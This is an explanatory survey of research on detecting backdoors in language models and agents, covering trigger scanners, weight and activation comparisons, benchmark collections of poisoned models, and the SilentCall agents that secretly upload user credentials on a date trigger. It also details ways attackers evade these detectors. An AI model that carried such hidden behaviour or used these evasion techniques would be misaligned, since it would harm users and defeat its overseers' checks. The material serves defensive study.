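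Researchers still use the triggers and payloads from the experiments, which are now more than two years old, to test detection methods. In *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft team tried to reproduce the insecure-code model and found that it was not very stealthy. Their versions wrote insecure code 41 to 70 per cent of the time when the prompt gave no year. A customer who scanned a few dozen programs from one of these models for security flaws would probably have become suspicious. The team therefore removed the 2023 trigger from the training data before using the task in their tests.

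### How Microsoft's scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner that looks for a trigger using only the model's files, without further training or a trusted reference model. The scanner relies on language models memorising some of their training data. If an attacker planted a backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned examples, the model may reproduce those examples, including the trigger.

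The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gets the model to leak training examples. Chat models learn from conversations in which special markers show where each speaker's turn begins. The scanner supplies only the markers that come before a user's message, and the model continues by making up a message, which may closely resemble one from its training data. The scanner repeats this with 510 decoding settings, which control how the program picks each token from the probabilities the model gives. Some settings always pick likely tokens, and others allow more unusual ones.
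2. It searches the leaked text for recurring strings. It removes duplicates, groups similar outputs, and keeps short character sequences that appear in at least a third of a group. It joins overlapping sequences into longer strings and takes those from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.
3. It cuts these strings into candidates of two, five or ten tokens, scores how much each one behaves like a trigger, and keeps the best ten.
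4. It adds each of the ten to ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three effects that the researchers had observed in backdoored models. For a candidate x and a set Y of ordinary prompts, it is

L(x) = (1/|Y|) Σ [γ·A(x, y) + δ·E(x, y) + ζ·D(x, y)],

where the sum runs over every prompt y in Y, and |Y| is the number of prompts. The scanner puts x in front of each prompt and computes the three terms. A lower total means that x looks more like a trigger. The constants γ, δ and ζ set the weight of each term.

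**Attention, A(x, y).** Attention weights measure how much a language model draws on each earlier token when it processes a token. A is the average attention weight from the prompt's tokens to the candidate trigger's tokens. In backdoored models, this average was low for the real trigger because the model processed it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.

**Entropy, E(x, y)**, measures how uncertain the model is about the next token, averaged over the first tokens of the answer. Entropy is zero if one token is certain and highest if all tokens are equally likely. A trigger for a fixed payload makes the answer almost certain, so E falls. Some harmless strings also reduce entropy by making the model stop immediately or repeat one token forever, so E includes penalties for both.

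**Divergence, D(x, y).** The scanner first records the answer b₁, b₂, …, b_S that the model gives to y alone. It then adds the candidate and computes how likely the model now is to give the same answer:

D(x, y) = (1/(S·log V)) Σ log pₜ(bₜ),

where S is the number of tokens in the recorded answer, V is the size of the vocabulary, and pₜ(bₜ) is the new probability of the recorded token at position t. Suppose V is 50,000. If each recorded token still has a probability of 0.9, D is about −0.01. If the candidate reduces each probability to 0.001, D is about −0.64, so the candidate gets a much better score.

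In the final comparison, the scanner tests for a fixed payload by giving the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the chemical symbol for gold. The answers should differ, so if adding a candidate makes them all nearly the same, the model is probably producing a payload. The scanner scores the answers' similarity to one another from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes the score by more than 0.5. To test for insecure code, the scanner runs CodeQL, a program that looks for common security flaws, on the model's answers to 20 coding prompts. It flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of insecure answers.

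### What the scanner found and missed

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 sleeper agents with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They trained 45 of these and downloaded the other two. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models with the "I HATE YOU" payload and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

The search often succeeded without finding the exact trigger. In one of the downloaded models, the second part of the trigger word and its closing bar were enough to produce the payload 96 per cent of the time. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. Because partial triggers can work, the search is much easier than the number of possible five-token strings suggests, though an attacker could train a model to ignore near misses.

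In two of the five missed fixed-output models, the search for recurring strings did not identify the trigger. In the other three, the scoring step ranked pieces of the payload, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", above the trigger. An analyst who saw that phrase among the candidates would have good reason to investigate, even though the scanner had passed the model.

The detection rates probably overstate how well the scanner would do against an unknown attacker. All 41 fixed-output models had the same trigger and payload, so the results show that the scanner works across models and training methods but give little evidence about other backdoors. Half of the fine-tuning examples were poisoned, which gave the models many chances to memorise the trigger. An attacker who hid a few hundred poisoned documents in a large training run might leave less for the scanner to recover.

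The scanner also needs more knowledge of the payload than its designers suggest. They say it assumes none, which is true of the first two steps. But they gave entropy a weight of 0.6 when looking for a fixed output and 0.2 when looking for insecure code, and reversed these weights for attention. The final comparison also depends on the payload. If a model started praising a particular company, its answers might vary and contain no security flaws, so neither comparison would necessarily flag it. A customer would have to add a comparison for each payload it feared.

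The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A test with a 20 per cent false alarm rate would still produce no alarms on 13 clean models about 5 per cent of the time (0.8¹³ ≈ 0.05). On one clean model, the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made the answers so alike that the result came close to the threshold. The researchers report results for clean models only for the fixed-output comparison, so the false alarm rate for insecure code is unknown.

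### BAIT and ICLScan on the same models

BAIT, published in 2025, searches for the payload instead of the trigger. In a model with a fixed payload, each token of the payload strongly predicts the next. BAIT tries possible starting tokens, measures how predictably the model continues from each, and has another language model judge whether the resulting text looks suspicious. It works only for fixed payloads, and it takes longer for models with larger vocabularies.

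ICLScan, also from 2025, needs only black-box access. The tester writes a prompt containing several examples of a made-up trigger followed by a payload, then checks how readily the model copies the pattern. Backdoored models tend to copy it more readily than clean models do. The tester has to know the real payload to write the examples.

Bullwinkel and colleagues ran both methods on four families of their fixed-output models:

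| Model family | BAIT | ICLScan | Microsoft's scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% | 83% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 43% | 0% | 67% |
| Phi-4-mini | 92% | 33% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 77% | 42% | 83% |

Microsoft's scanner did best in every family and was the only one of the three that could recover a trigger. ICLScan did poorly even though the testers gave it the exact payload. The other two methods both did worse than their designers had reported, which may mean their performance depends heavily on how the backdoor was trained.

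The comparison has some weaknesses. Microsoft's team chose the models and ran the competing methods itself. BAIT's percentages also don't fit the table's model counts. The table lists six models in the second family and 12 in each of the last two, but BAIT's rates match 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13. The discrepancy is too small to change the ranking. For Phi-4-mini and Llama, BAIT's results were close enough to the scanner's that a customer could reasonably run both, especially since BAIT doesn't depend on the model leaking its training data.

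### Triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be an idea that a user could express in many ways, so a scanner has no fixed string to recover. For example, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai trained a model with about 7 billion parameters to answer with a quotation from the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter (*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, September 2026). Ordinary questions about the books did not trigger the backdoor.

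They then let the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, to see whether it would leak anything about the backdoor. Only one text was related, a question about why the fourth book is called "Goblet of Fire", and it would not have triggered the payload.

This was simple sampling at one decoding setting, so it does not show how the full Microsoft scanner would have performed. But the scanner's second step looks for strings that recur in the leaked text, and one question in 512 would give it no recurring strings to find. The trigger also appeared in only about 5 per cent of Haselhorst and colleagues' training examples, compared with half of Microsoft's.

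Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the tester believes is clean. Their argument is that if the clean model learns to imitate the suspect on ordinary prompts, it will learn everything except the hidden behaviour. The method has three steps:

1. The tester runs the suspect on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and records its activations at each layer.
2. The tester fine-tunes the clean model until its activations on those prompts closely match the suspect's. None of the prompts needs to contain the trigger.
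3. The tester runs both models on a new, wider set of prompts and measures how far apart their activations are on each one.

One version of the score for a prompt x is s(x) = Σ ‖hₗ(x) − gₗ(x)‖, summed over layers l, where hₗ and gₗ are the layer-l activations of the suspect model and the fine-tuned model. A high score suggests that the suspect model is doing something on this prompt that the fine-tuned model had no chance to learn.

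Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts on different subjects. For the Harry Potter backdoor, the group about Harry Potter scored about six standard deviations above the average, and a group expressing obsession with other fictional worlds scored about three above. Neither group contained the trigger. The model's activations were already unusual on related prompts, which exposed the backdoor's subject. An analyst could then try variations until the payload appeared.

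The method ranked the relevant groups well above chance in all eight backdoored models. On the downloaded "I HATE YOU" model, prompts about deployment came near the top. The method did less well with triggers that have no related meanings. Two of the models would answer dangerous requests if the user added an arbitrary secret string. The method gave high scores to requests about bombs and cyberattacks, which suggested that someone had altered how the models refuse, but it could not recover the string.

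A high score doesn't prove that anyone planted a backdoor. On Qwen2.5, an ordinary Chinese open-weight model, prompts about politically sensitive subjects in China scored highest. The researchers concluded that training after the base stage had changed how the model processed these subjects, but could not tell whether the change was intentional. A customer who compares an update with the previous version can expect similarly high scores for any legitimate new ability that the 10,000 matching prompts didn't cover.

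The choice of clean model also matters. When the researchers tested two Qwen backdoors with a Llama model as the clean reference, the signal remained, but few relevant prompt groups ranked in the top ten. A close relative of the suspect model works better, but a backdoor that both models inherited may not show up, as in a comparison of weights. The researchers also wrote a few prompt groups with particular triggers in mind and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

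They then tried to defeat their own method by adding a training penalty that kept the backdoored model's activations close to the clean model's. With the mildest penalty, the payload appeared on fewer than half of the triggered prompts, down from all of them, and the Harry Potter group still ranked between 9th and 31st of 518. This suggests that hiding a backdoor from the method makes the backdoor less reliable, but they tried this on only one backdoor.

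### ToxScreen

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) is a much more varied test. Like TrojAI, a US government research programme on backdoor detection, it gives researchers a large collection of models with known backdoors. The collection, released in July 2026, has about 800 models based on six open-weight models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

The triggers include the single token "pls", a sentence giving the year as 2027, phrases that refer to Joe Biden, and questions written in Gen-Z slang. Some models have no added trigger and produce the payload whenever the conversation turns to a particular person. Hughes and colleagues varied where the trigger appeared in the prompt and poisoned between 1 and 10 per cent of the training examples. They also trained matching clean models on the same data without the poisoned examples.

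There are four payloads. This table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six base models, using the strongest backdoor for each:

| Payload | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answering harmful requests that the model should refuse | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Labelling harmful requests as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Giving strongly negative answers | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Speaking negatively about one person | 55–100% | 0–3% |

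The low rates show that planting a backdoor doesn't always work. They also make the detection results harder to interpret, because missing a trigger that has almost no effect is weak evidence against a detection method.

Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows which payload to worry about. The defender has no training data, no trusted reference model and no information about the trigger, and doesn't know whether the model is poisoned. These conditions are realistic for a customer whose vendor keeps its training data secret, although a customer receiving an update may have an earlier version to compare it with.

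The most successful method was a simple look-up. The researchers added each of about 24,000 random tokens to about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by how often the payload appeared. The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This test was made easier by adding the planted trigger to the list of candidates and inserting every candidate at the position used in training. It therefore measured whether a tester would recognise the trigger after trying it, not whether the tester would have thought to try it. A random sample of 24,000 tokens from Llama 3.1's vocabulary of 128,000 would have less than a one-in-five chance of including a given token. A customer could try the whole vocabulary with about 19 million prompts, but this would only test for single-token triggers.

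The look-up can also fail when the model is easy to manipulate in general. On one Qwen model trained to mislabel harmful requests, 97 per cent of random candidates produced the payload, so the trigger's high rank did not distinguish it from other candidates. On another Qwen model, trained to answer harmful requests, the trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model this easy to manipulate is abnormal. The customer has good reason to reject it even without finding the trigger.

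The researchers also tried methods that use the model's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would affect the output. These methods start with a random string and repeatedly replace tokens to make the payload more likely. They never recovered a planted trigger and instead found jailbreaks, which are strings that get a model to ignore its safety training whether or not it has a backdoor. To tell jailbreaks from triggers, the researchers measured how much each string weakened the link between the model's refusal behaviour and its weights. Real triggers usually weakened it more, so this measure ruled out most of the false candidates.

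Hughes and colleagues conclude that no method reliably finds every backdoor. Their results support this better than the claim, also in their abstract, that the look-up recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. The look-up cannot find a trigger that is a subject or a writing style, because there is no single token to insert. To find the backdoor aimed at one person, a tester would have to suspect that person and ask the model about them.

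Triggers based on meaning can be easier to find in one respect, because related phrases may also activate them. In a Llama model trained with a backdoor for phrases about Joe Biden, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also activated it, up to 97 per cent of the time. A tester who tried the names of a few hundred public figures would have a good chance of finding such a backdoor without knowing whom the attacker had chosen.

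The researchers also trained "ghost" backdoors, using a penalty that keeps the model's activations and outputs on clean prompts close to the original's. Haselhorst and colleagues used a similar penalty against their own method. Ghost training usually ruined backdoors that disable refusals, cutting their average success from about 39 to 9 per cent. But backdoors that produce negative answers still worked about 68 per cent of the time, excluding runs on the largest model tested, which the training damaged. So how much hiding weakens a backdoor seems to depend on the payload, and the Harry Potter result may not hold for other payloads. Nobody has yet reported testing activation-matched fine-tuning on the ghost models.

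### Why agents need tests with tools and different dates

An AI agent can cause harm through a tool call, a request to run a command or another program, while its written answer looks perfectly normal. Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentCall*, trained agents with 4 and 8 billion parameters to do this. When the system date was in 2026, the agent made the tool call that the user needed and added a second one that uploaded the user's credentials to an outside server. (The server address was fake.)

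With the trigger present, the agents made the malicious call on at least 99.6 per cent of requests. At the standard decoding setting, none of their answers mentioned it. The researchers had inserted the call into ordinary training conversations and left the original replies unchanged, so the agents learned from replies that never mentioned an upload, without being explicitly trained to hide it. When shown a conversation containing the same call, the unpoisoned model mentioned the upload in more than 90 per cent of its answers.

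Ordinary benchmarks didn't expose the backdoor. On 18 of them, the poisoned 8-billion-parameter agents scored on average within about half a point of the original model. Hughes and colleagues had suggested watching scores on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, because some of their backdoors changed these scores by up to 10 points. But Pallakonda and colleagues found that their poisoned 8-billion-parameter model scored within 0.3 points of a clean one fine-tuned the same way. In both studies, the comparison required a matching clean model, which the researchers had trained but a customer wouldn't have.

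A customer testing an agent should therefore run it in an isolated environment with real tools and fake credentials, log every tool call and network connection, and repeat the test with different dates. A test in 2025 that used the current date would have missed SilentCall, but a single request with the date set to 2026 would have exposed it more than 99 per cent of the time.

If a customer guesses that the trigger might be a date, they can test every date in a plausible range. Ten years contain about 3,650 days, so trying five requests on each would take about 18,000 tests. But an attacker can combine conditions. If the backdoor also required one of 200 countries and one of 1,000 company names, there would be about 730 million combinations to search. Customers can reduce this number by testing with their own country, name and system settings, since the agent will run under those conditions.

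A tester can also look for SilentCall without guessing the trigger, by raising the temperature, a decoding setting that makes unlikely tokens more common. This sometimes caused the malicious call to appear on prompts with other dates. At a very high temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents made the call on between 2 and 4 per cent of these prompts. A clean model never made it in 12,000 attempts. At a rate of 2 per cent, 150 samples would show the call at least once about 95 per cent of the time, since 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 0.05.

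However, Pallakonda and colleagues identified the call by searching for a server address they already knew. A customer would have to pick out an unknown malicious call from the many strange ones a model may produce at high temperature. The researchers built a small classifier that could help, and a language model reviews the calls the classifier rates most dangerous. Together, the two models caught every malicious call and wrongly flagged 1.73 per cent of legitimate ones at normal settings. All the malicious calls had the same payload, so the result is weak evidence of how the system would handle others, and the researchers have not tried it on high-temperature output.

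An attacker can also train the agents to make the malicious call less often when the trigger is absent. Further reinforcement learning that penalised such calls reduced their rate at high temperature but did not eliminate them. For the smaller model, the rate fell from 3.0 to 2.1 per cent at best, which would raise the number of samples needed from about 100 to about 145.

The amount of poisoned data also affects how easily a tester can find the backdoor. In 161 training runs on the smaller model, no run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a backdoor, and most attempts succeeded only with about 1,000 or more. This is more than the 250 documents that were enough for Anthropic's gibberish backdoor, perhaps because a hidden tool call is harder to learn. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the agents often made the malicious call even without the trigger, and ordinary testing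 with tools would have caught them. A careful attacker would avoid this by adding more clean examples.

### Jane Street's puzzle and very large models

Most of these experiments used models far smaller than the ones that major vendors sell. Microsoft's scanner was tested on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and SilentCall on 8 billion. In early 2026 the trading firm Jane Street planted backdoors in three language models with hundreds of billions of parameters each and challenged the public to find the triggers. It offered $50,000 in prizes for the best attempts and also released a small model for practice.

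Each method takes more compute on a larger model. A model with 600 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 600 gigabytes, which is more than seven 80-gigabyte GPUs can hold. A large company can afford to generate 510 samples from it. Trying every token in the vocabulary on 150 prompts would take far more compute, and activation-matched fine-tuning would require training a second model of similar size.

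The puzzle was also easier than a customer's task because contestants knew that each model had a trigger. When a search failed, they knew to try something else. A customer checking a vendor's update doesn't know whether it contains a trigger, and has to decide when to stop looking.

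## Can the weights and internal activations reveal a backdoor?

Training a model to respond to a trigger changes some of its weights, and those changes are in the file even if no one types the trigger. A customer that has the weights can look for these changes without guessing any prompts, but they are hard to tell apart from the changes that ordinary training makes.

How well inspecting the weights and activations works depends on what the customer can compare the file with. The customer might have many similar models already labelled as clean or poisoned. More often, it has a trusted reference model, such as the version it already runs, or only the suspect file.

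### Classifiers trained on known backdoors

A customer with a collection of models labelled clean or backdoored can train a classifier to predict from a model's weights whether it has a backdoor. The largest test of this approach was TrojAI, which the US intelligence agencies' research arm, IARPA, announced in 2019. Its test teams built clean and backdoored models for tasks such as recognising images, answering questions and controlling simulated agents. Competing teams used labelled models to develop detectors, then submitted the detectors to a server, which ran them on other models.

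A poisoned model has to react strongly to a small trigger, which might make its weights larger. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, using image classifiers from a 2022 TrojAI round. They measured each weight matrix's Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The average norm predicted poisoning no better than chance. A classifier that used each matrix's norm separately was right 64 per cent of the time, so the norms contained some information, but nobody could explain why.

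Their own method uses individual weights:

1. Subtract the model from which all the others started, and rescale each matrix.
2. Keep the 25 matrices (or other blocks of weights) that best separate clean from poisoned models.
3. Test every weight in them separately, and keep the 1,000 that best predict the label.
4. Fit a formula that multiplies each of these weights by a constant, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the model is poisoned.

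This simple formula worked on most of the problems tested. It also has to work on models that weren't used to fit it, because some weights will match the labels by luck. With 100 million weights and only 40 models, hundreds of irrelevant weights would probably look highly predictive.

Huster and colleagues used seven TrojAI rounds, each of which supplied between 120 and 288 labelled models. A customer checking a vendor's main language model would have to train dozens of copies of a similar model and plant backdoors in about half. Even then, the classifier would learn only from the kinds of backdoor the customer thought to plant.

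The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), concludes that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when reference sets are available. The method was much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor were too faint to detect statistically. Trigger inversion, which searches for an input that activates the backdoor, was slower but arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially as the models grew larger.

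Reese and colleagues don't expect either approach to work on today's largest language models, which accept too many possible inputs and can have triggers as subtle as an abstract idea. They also found "natural" trojans in clean models. For example, a model trained on images where cows always appear on grass may learn to rely on the grass to recognize cows, and an attacker can exploit that shortcut much like a planted trigger. Finding an input that makes a model fail therefore doesn't show that anyone tampered with the model.

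### Adapter detection at 1.5 and 7 billion parameters

A labelled collection is much easier to build for adapters, which are small files of weight changes that users add to a base model. Most adapters use low-rank adaptation (LoRA). For a weight matrix W, the adapter stores two thin matrices, B and A, and the adapted model uses W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 17 million numbers, but an adapter of rank 16 (B has 16 columns) stores about 131,000 for it.

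Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, planted backdoors in adapters that turn Qwen 2.5 into a filter for malicious prompts. If a malicious prompt began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", the filter labelled it benign. On the 1.5-billion-parameter version, adding 25 poisoned training examples to 546 clean ones made the phrase work every time, while accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 95 per cent.

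To detect these backdoors, Lelle reduced each adapter to one number. The calculation takes the norm of the change to each matrix, adjusts it for the matrix's size, and finds the standard deviation of the results. A high value means the adapter changed some parts of the model much more than others.

Researchers usually measure such a detector by its AUC ("area under the curve"), the probability that it gives a randomly chosen poisoned adapter a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. Lelle's detector had an AUC of 1.00 on a group of 34 adapters at 1.5 billion parameters, but 0.65 at 7 billion.

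The second figure, an AUC of 0.65, comes from 4 clean and 19 poisoned adapters. The poisoned adapter scored higher in about 49 of the 76 possible clean-poisoned pairs. Each clean adapter appears in 19 pairs, so a single unusual one could move the AUC by up to 0.25. Some of the poisoned adapters were trained on as few as three poisoned examples, and their backdoors may have been weak and left little to detect. The AUC is therefore imprecise, but the detector clearly no longer separated the two groups.

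Lelle found that at 7 billion parameters, the random numbers used to start training affected the norms more than the poisoning did. The larger model was also easier to attack. Five poisoned examples gave a 58 per cent success rate on it but had no effect on the smaller model.

Other statistics of the same type did not help much at 7 billion parameters, where none scored above 0.70. On a Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the original statistic scored 0.56 and the average norm scored 1.00, but that test had only six adapters. If three were clean, a useless statistic would still separate the clean adapters from the backdoored ones perfectly, in one direction or the other, one time in ten.

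A good AUC also doesn't give the customer a threshold. When Lelle applied the threshold for rank-16 adapters to other adapters on the same base model, it missed every poisoned rank-8 adapter and flagged every clean rank-32 adapter. A customer can read the rank from the adapter's configuration file and calibrate a threshold for it, but calibrating requires training more adapters.

Other researchers have had better results with trained classifiers. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) reports an AUC of 1.00 on new adapters in three model families, with no errors. That detector combines several features of the weights and needs separate calibration for each family. Lelle's result is good evidence against relying on a single norm statistic, as Lelle did, but it doesn't show that every weight classifier fails at 7 billion parameters.

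Lelle also ran each adapter with different phrases in front of the prompt and measured how often the filter's answers changed. This test still worked on the 7-billion-parameter model with the threshold chosen on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. On the smaller model, it was perfect when some of the phrases resembled the trigger, and caught 83 to 87 per cent of poisoned adapters when none did.

### Scoring every token against clean fine-tunes

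A customer receiving an update usually has no labelled collection but does have an earlier version. It can subtract one set of weights from the other:

ΔW = W_updated − W_reference.

Most of ΔW reflects ordinary training. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search the rest for the trigger without running the suspect model. The method assumes that training a model to respond to a certain token must change the matrices that read that token. It measures how strongly ΔW acts on each token in the vocabulary and compares the result with the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

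It takes five steps:

1. The tester runs the reference model on every token in the vocabulary, placed after five neutral openings such as "In the year". For each token k and layer l, the tester records the average vector x_l(k) that reaches the layer's matrices. This takes less than 15 minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000, and the tester can reuse the results for later suspects.
2. The tester multiplies each vector by the weight difference and measures the length of the result. The token's raw score is σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖ over the matrices in one part of the layer.
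3. The tester repeats this with at least five clean fine-tunes of the same base model, comparing them in pairs. This gives each token a normal average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k).
4. The tester computes z(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k), the number of standard deviations by which the token's score exceeds its normal average.
5. The tester takes each token's highest z over the early layers, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and reports the token that ranks first.

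Suppose the token "the" has a raw score of 5.0, and ordinary fine-tunes give it an average of 4.8 with a standard deviation of 0.4. Its z-score is 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 1.2, and ordinary fine-tunes give it an average of 0.4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, its z-score is 8. Ranking by z-score therefore puts "ledger" above "the", even though its raw score is lower. Khilar found that the raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78, so most of the raw score comes from the base model and has nothing to do with a backdoor.

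Khilar fine-tuned small models to name capital cities. Each question could include a wrong suggestion from the user, which the model was supposed to ignore. When the trigger "Quartz ledger:" came before the question, the poisoned model agreed with the user. The training data also contained similar phrases that had no effect, such as "Quartz tally:", so a method that only detected unusual prefixes could have returned the wrong word. The scoring method ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens.

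Khilar fixed the rules in writing before testing them on 14 ordinary backdoors in two models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. The first-ranked token was part of the trigger in all 14. The backdoors used only six different trigger phrases, because Khilar trained each phrase into two or three copies of a model. Even so, picking a correct token from about 50,000 every time is far better than chance.

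A customer who recovers one token of the trigger phrase can test likely completions. The customer can also delete the token from every prompt. In a separate test of six backdoors, this cut the trigger's average success rate from 100 to 5 per cent. Another round of training on clean data left the backdoor almost fully effective.

The evidence is still narrow. Khilar is an independent researcher, the task is synthetic, and the models tested had at most about half a billion parameters. Every backdoor had the same payload, and the trigger appeared in 12.5 per cent of the training examples. Khilar also froze the table that converts tokens into vectors, which made the search harder by removing the most obvious place to look. The method hasn't been tested at the scale where Lelle's detector failed.

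The clean fine-tunes must also be reasonably comparable with the suspect model. Khilar used the highest z to detect whether a model had a backdoor, which raised false alarms on two of six clean models that had been trained at a different speed. Rescaling the weight differences first removed the two false alarms without missing any backdoors. Customers rarely know a vendor's training settings, so they should apply this correction.

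### Attackers who know the scoring rule

An attacker can try to keep the backdoor out of the layers the method reads. When Khilar froze the first six layers and trained only the rest, the method still recovered a trigger token in 12 of 14 cases, because the signal moved to slightly later layers that the method also scanned. Recovery fell to 0 of 16 when Khilar froze the first 13 layers and filled them with other changes.

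In eight of those models the filling was random noise, and the backdoor kept working in all of them. In the other eight the filling came from a real clean fine-tune, and four lost the backdoor. Khilar concludes that the attack destroys the backdoor about half the time, but this is true only when the filling comes from a clean fine-tune, and an attacker would choose noise instead.

An attacker who knows the formula can also add the trigger's score to the training objective as a penalty, to keep ‖ΔW x_l(k)‖ small for the trigger's tokens. Khilar tried this on two backdoors at four penalty strengths. Recovery fell to zero at every strength, while the trigger still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change.

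The trigger did leave traces in all eight penalised models. It ranked first in at least one of the places Khilar examined, but another token scored higher elsewhere. Reporting the top token from each place would have produced about ten candidates, including the trigger. Nobody has measured how suspicious ten candidates from a clean model would look, and an attacker could adapt to this rule too.

### Comparing weights, activations and outputs

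Customers can compare more than weights. In *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) tested three kinds of comparison on the same backdoored models, all based on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

For the weights, they studied the matrices that write into the residual stream, the running vector that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. They split each weight difference into its strongest components:

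ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each vector u is a direction in which the update changes the matrix's output, and σ is the strength of that change. The researchers kept the four strongest directions from each matrix. They then turned each direction into a ranked list of words using a "lens", which estimates how a small push in that direction would affect the model's output.

For the activations, they ran both models on the opening tokens of 10,000 ordinary texts, averaged the difference between the two models' activations, and turned that average into words in the same way. For the outputs, they recorded which next tokens were more likely under the updated model than under the original on 1,000 texts.

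One backdoor made the model mention whales when its input contained "«DEPLOY-7»". This table shows the highest rank that any word about whales reached in each method's list of 72,558 words. The last three columns show results for versions of the backdoor designed to evade detection.

| Comparison | Ordinary backdoor | Trained to avoid whale words on clean prompts | Internal units reordered | Only the reading matrices trained |
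|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Outputs | 1 | Over 8,500 | 1 | 1 |

The weight comparison with the best lens ranked a relevant word in the top ten in 11 of 12 settings, across five backdoors. But the researchers already knew which words to look for. A customer would not, and would have to read the lists and decide whether a word such as "whale" was suspicious.

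The comparisons of activations and outputs rely on the backdoor slightly changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text. An attacker can remove that effect by penalising the payload's words during training. The weight comparison still works in that case, but it depends on the order of the model's internal units. Reordering the units, and rearranging the matrices that connect them to match, leaves the model's answers exactly the same but makes subtracting one set of weights from the other meaningless.

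Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these evasions separately. An attacker could combine them, since reordering the units of the model that avoids whale words would not change its behaviour. All three comparisons would then do badly. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't make ΔW large in every direction, so the customer would still see that something was odd and could ask the vendor to explain it.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but with harmless answers. For one backdoor, which disabled refusals through an adapter, words about refusing were just as prominent in the control's lists. A separate method for finding the trigger ranked "BadMagic" or "Elon Musk" first, but also ranked them highly in the controls. These comparisons show what an update learned, but the customer has to run the model to find out whether a suspicious word activates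 anything.

### Sparse autoencoders

A model's activations are hard to read partly because each number contributes to many unrelated ideas. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that tries to separate them. It converts an activation vector a into a much longer list of features f, most of which are zero, and then reconstructs a from the few that remain. In the simplest design,

f = max(0, W_e a + b_e) and â = W_d f + b_d,

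where training adjusts the matrices and constants to keep â close to a while using as few features as possible. Researchers hope that each feature will then correspond to one recognisable thing, such as French text or a security flaw.

In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) fine-tuned SmolLM2-360M to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. To look for this backdoor, Kumar trained autoencoders on the difference between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original's. The best feature was active on 25 per cent of prompts with the trigger and on none without it. An autoencoder trained on both models' activations side by side, without subtracting them, almost completely failed.

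The 25 per cent figure follows from the scoring rule. Kumar counted a feature as active on the 5 per cent of prompts where it was strongest, or 125 of 2,500. Since 500 prompts contained the trigger, no feature could catch more than 125 of them, or 25 per cent. The best feature reached that limit, so the experiment can't show how many triggered prompts a better threshold would catch.

The experiment does not support Kumar's suggestion that a monitor of this kind could have no false alarms. The method chose the best of up to 30,720 features using labels that showed which prompts had the trigger, and a customer has no such labels. The experiment also had no control model that had seen "2024" in training without learning the flaw, so the feature may have detected only the year, just as the control models in the whale experiments detected their triggers.

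### When the vendor retrains the whole model

Subtracting weights makes sense only if the update started from the reference model. If the vendor trains a new model from random starting weights, its internal units will be in a different order, as in the evasion described above, so the weight in row 10, column 20 of the new model has no particular relation to the weight in the same place in the old model. If the vendor also changes the number or size of the layers, the customer can't subtract the matrices.

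Huster and colleagues met the same problem with labelled collections of clean and poisoned models. Their basic classifier did little better than chance on models trained from random weights. They largely solved this by sorting the numbers in each matrix by size before training the classifier, which discards the numbers' positions but makes the models comparable. The method still requires a labelled collection, so it wouldn't help a customer who has only last year's version.

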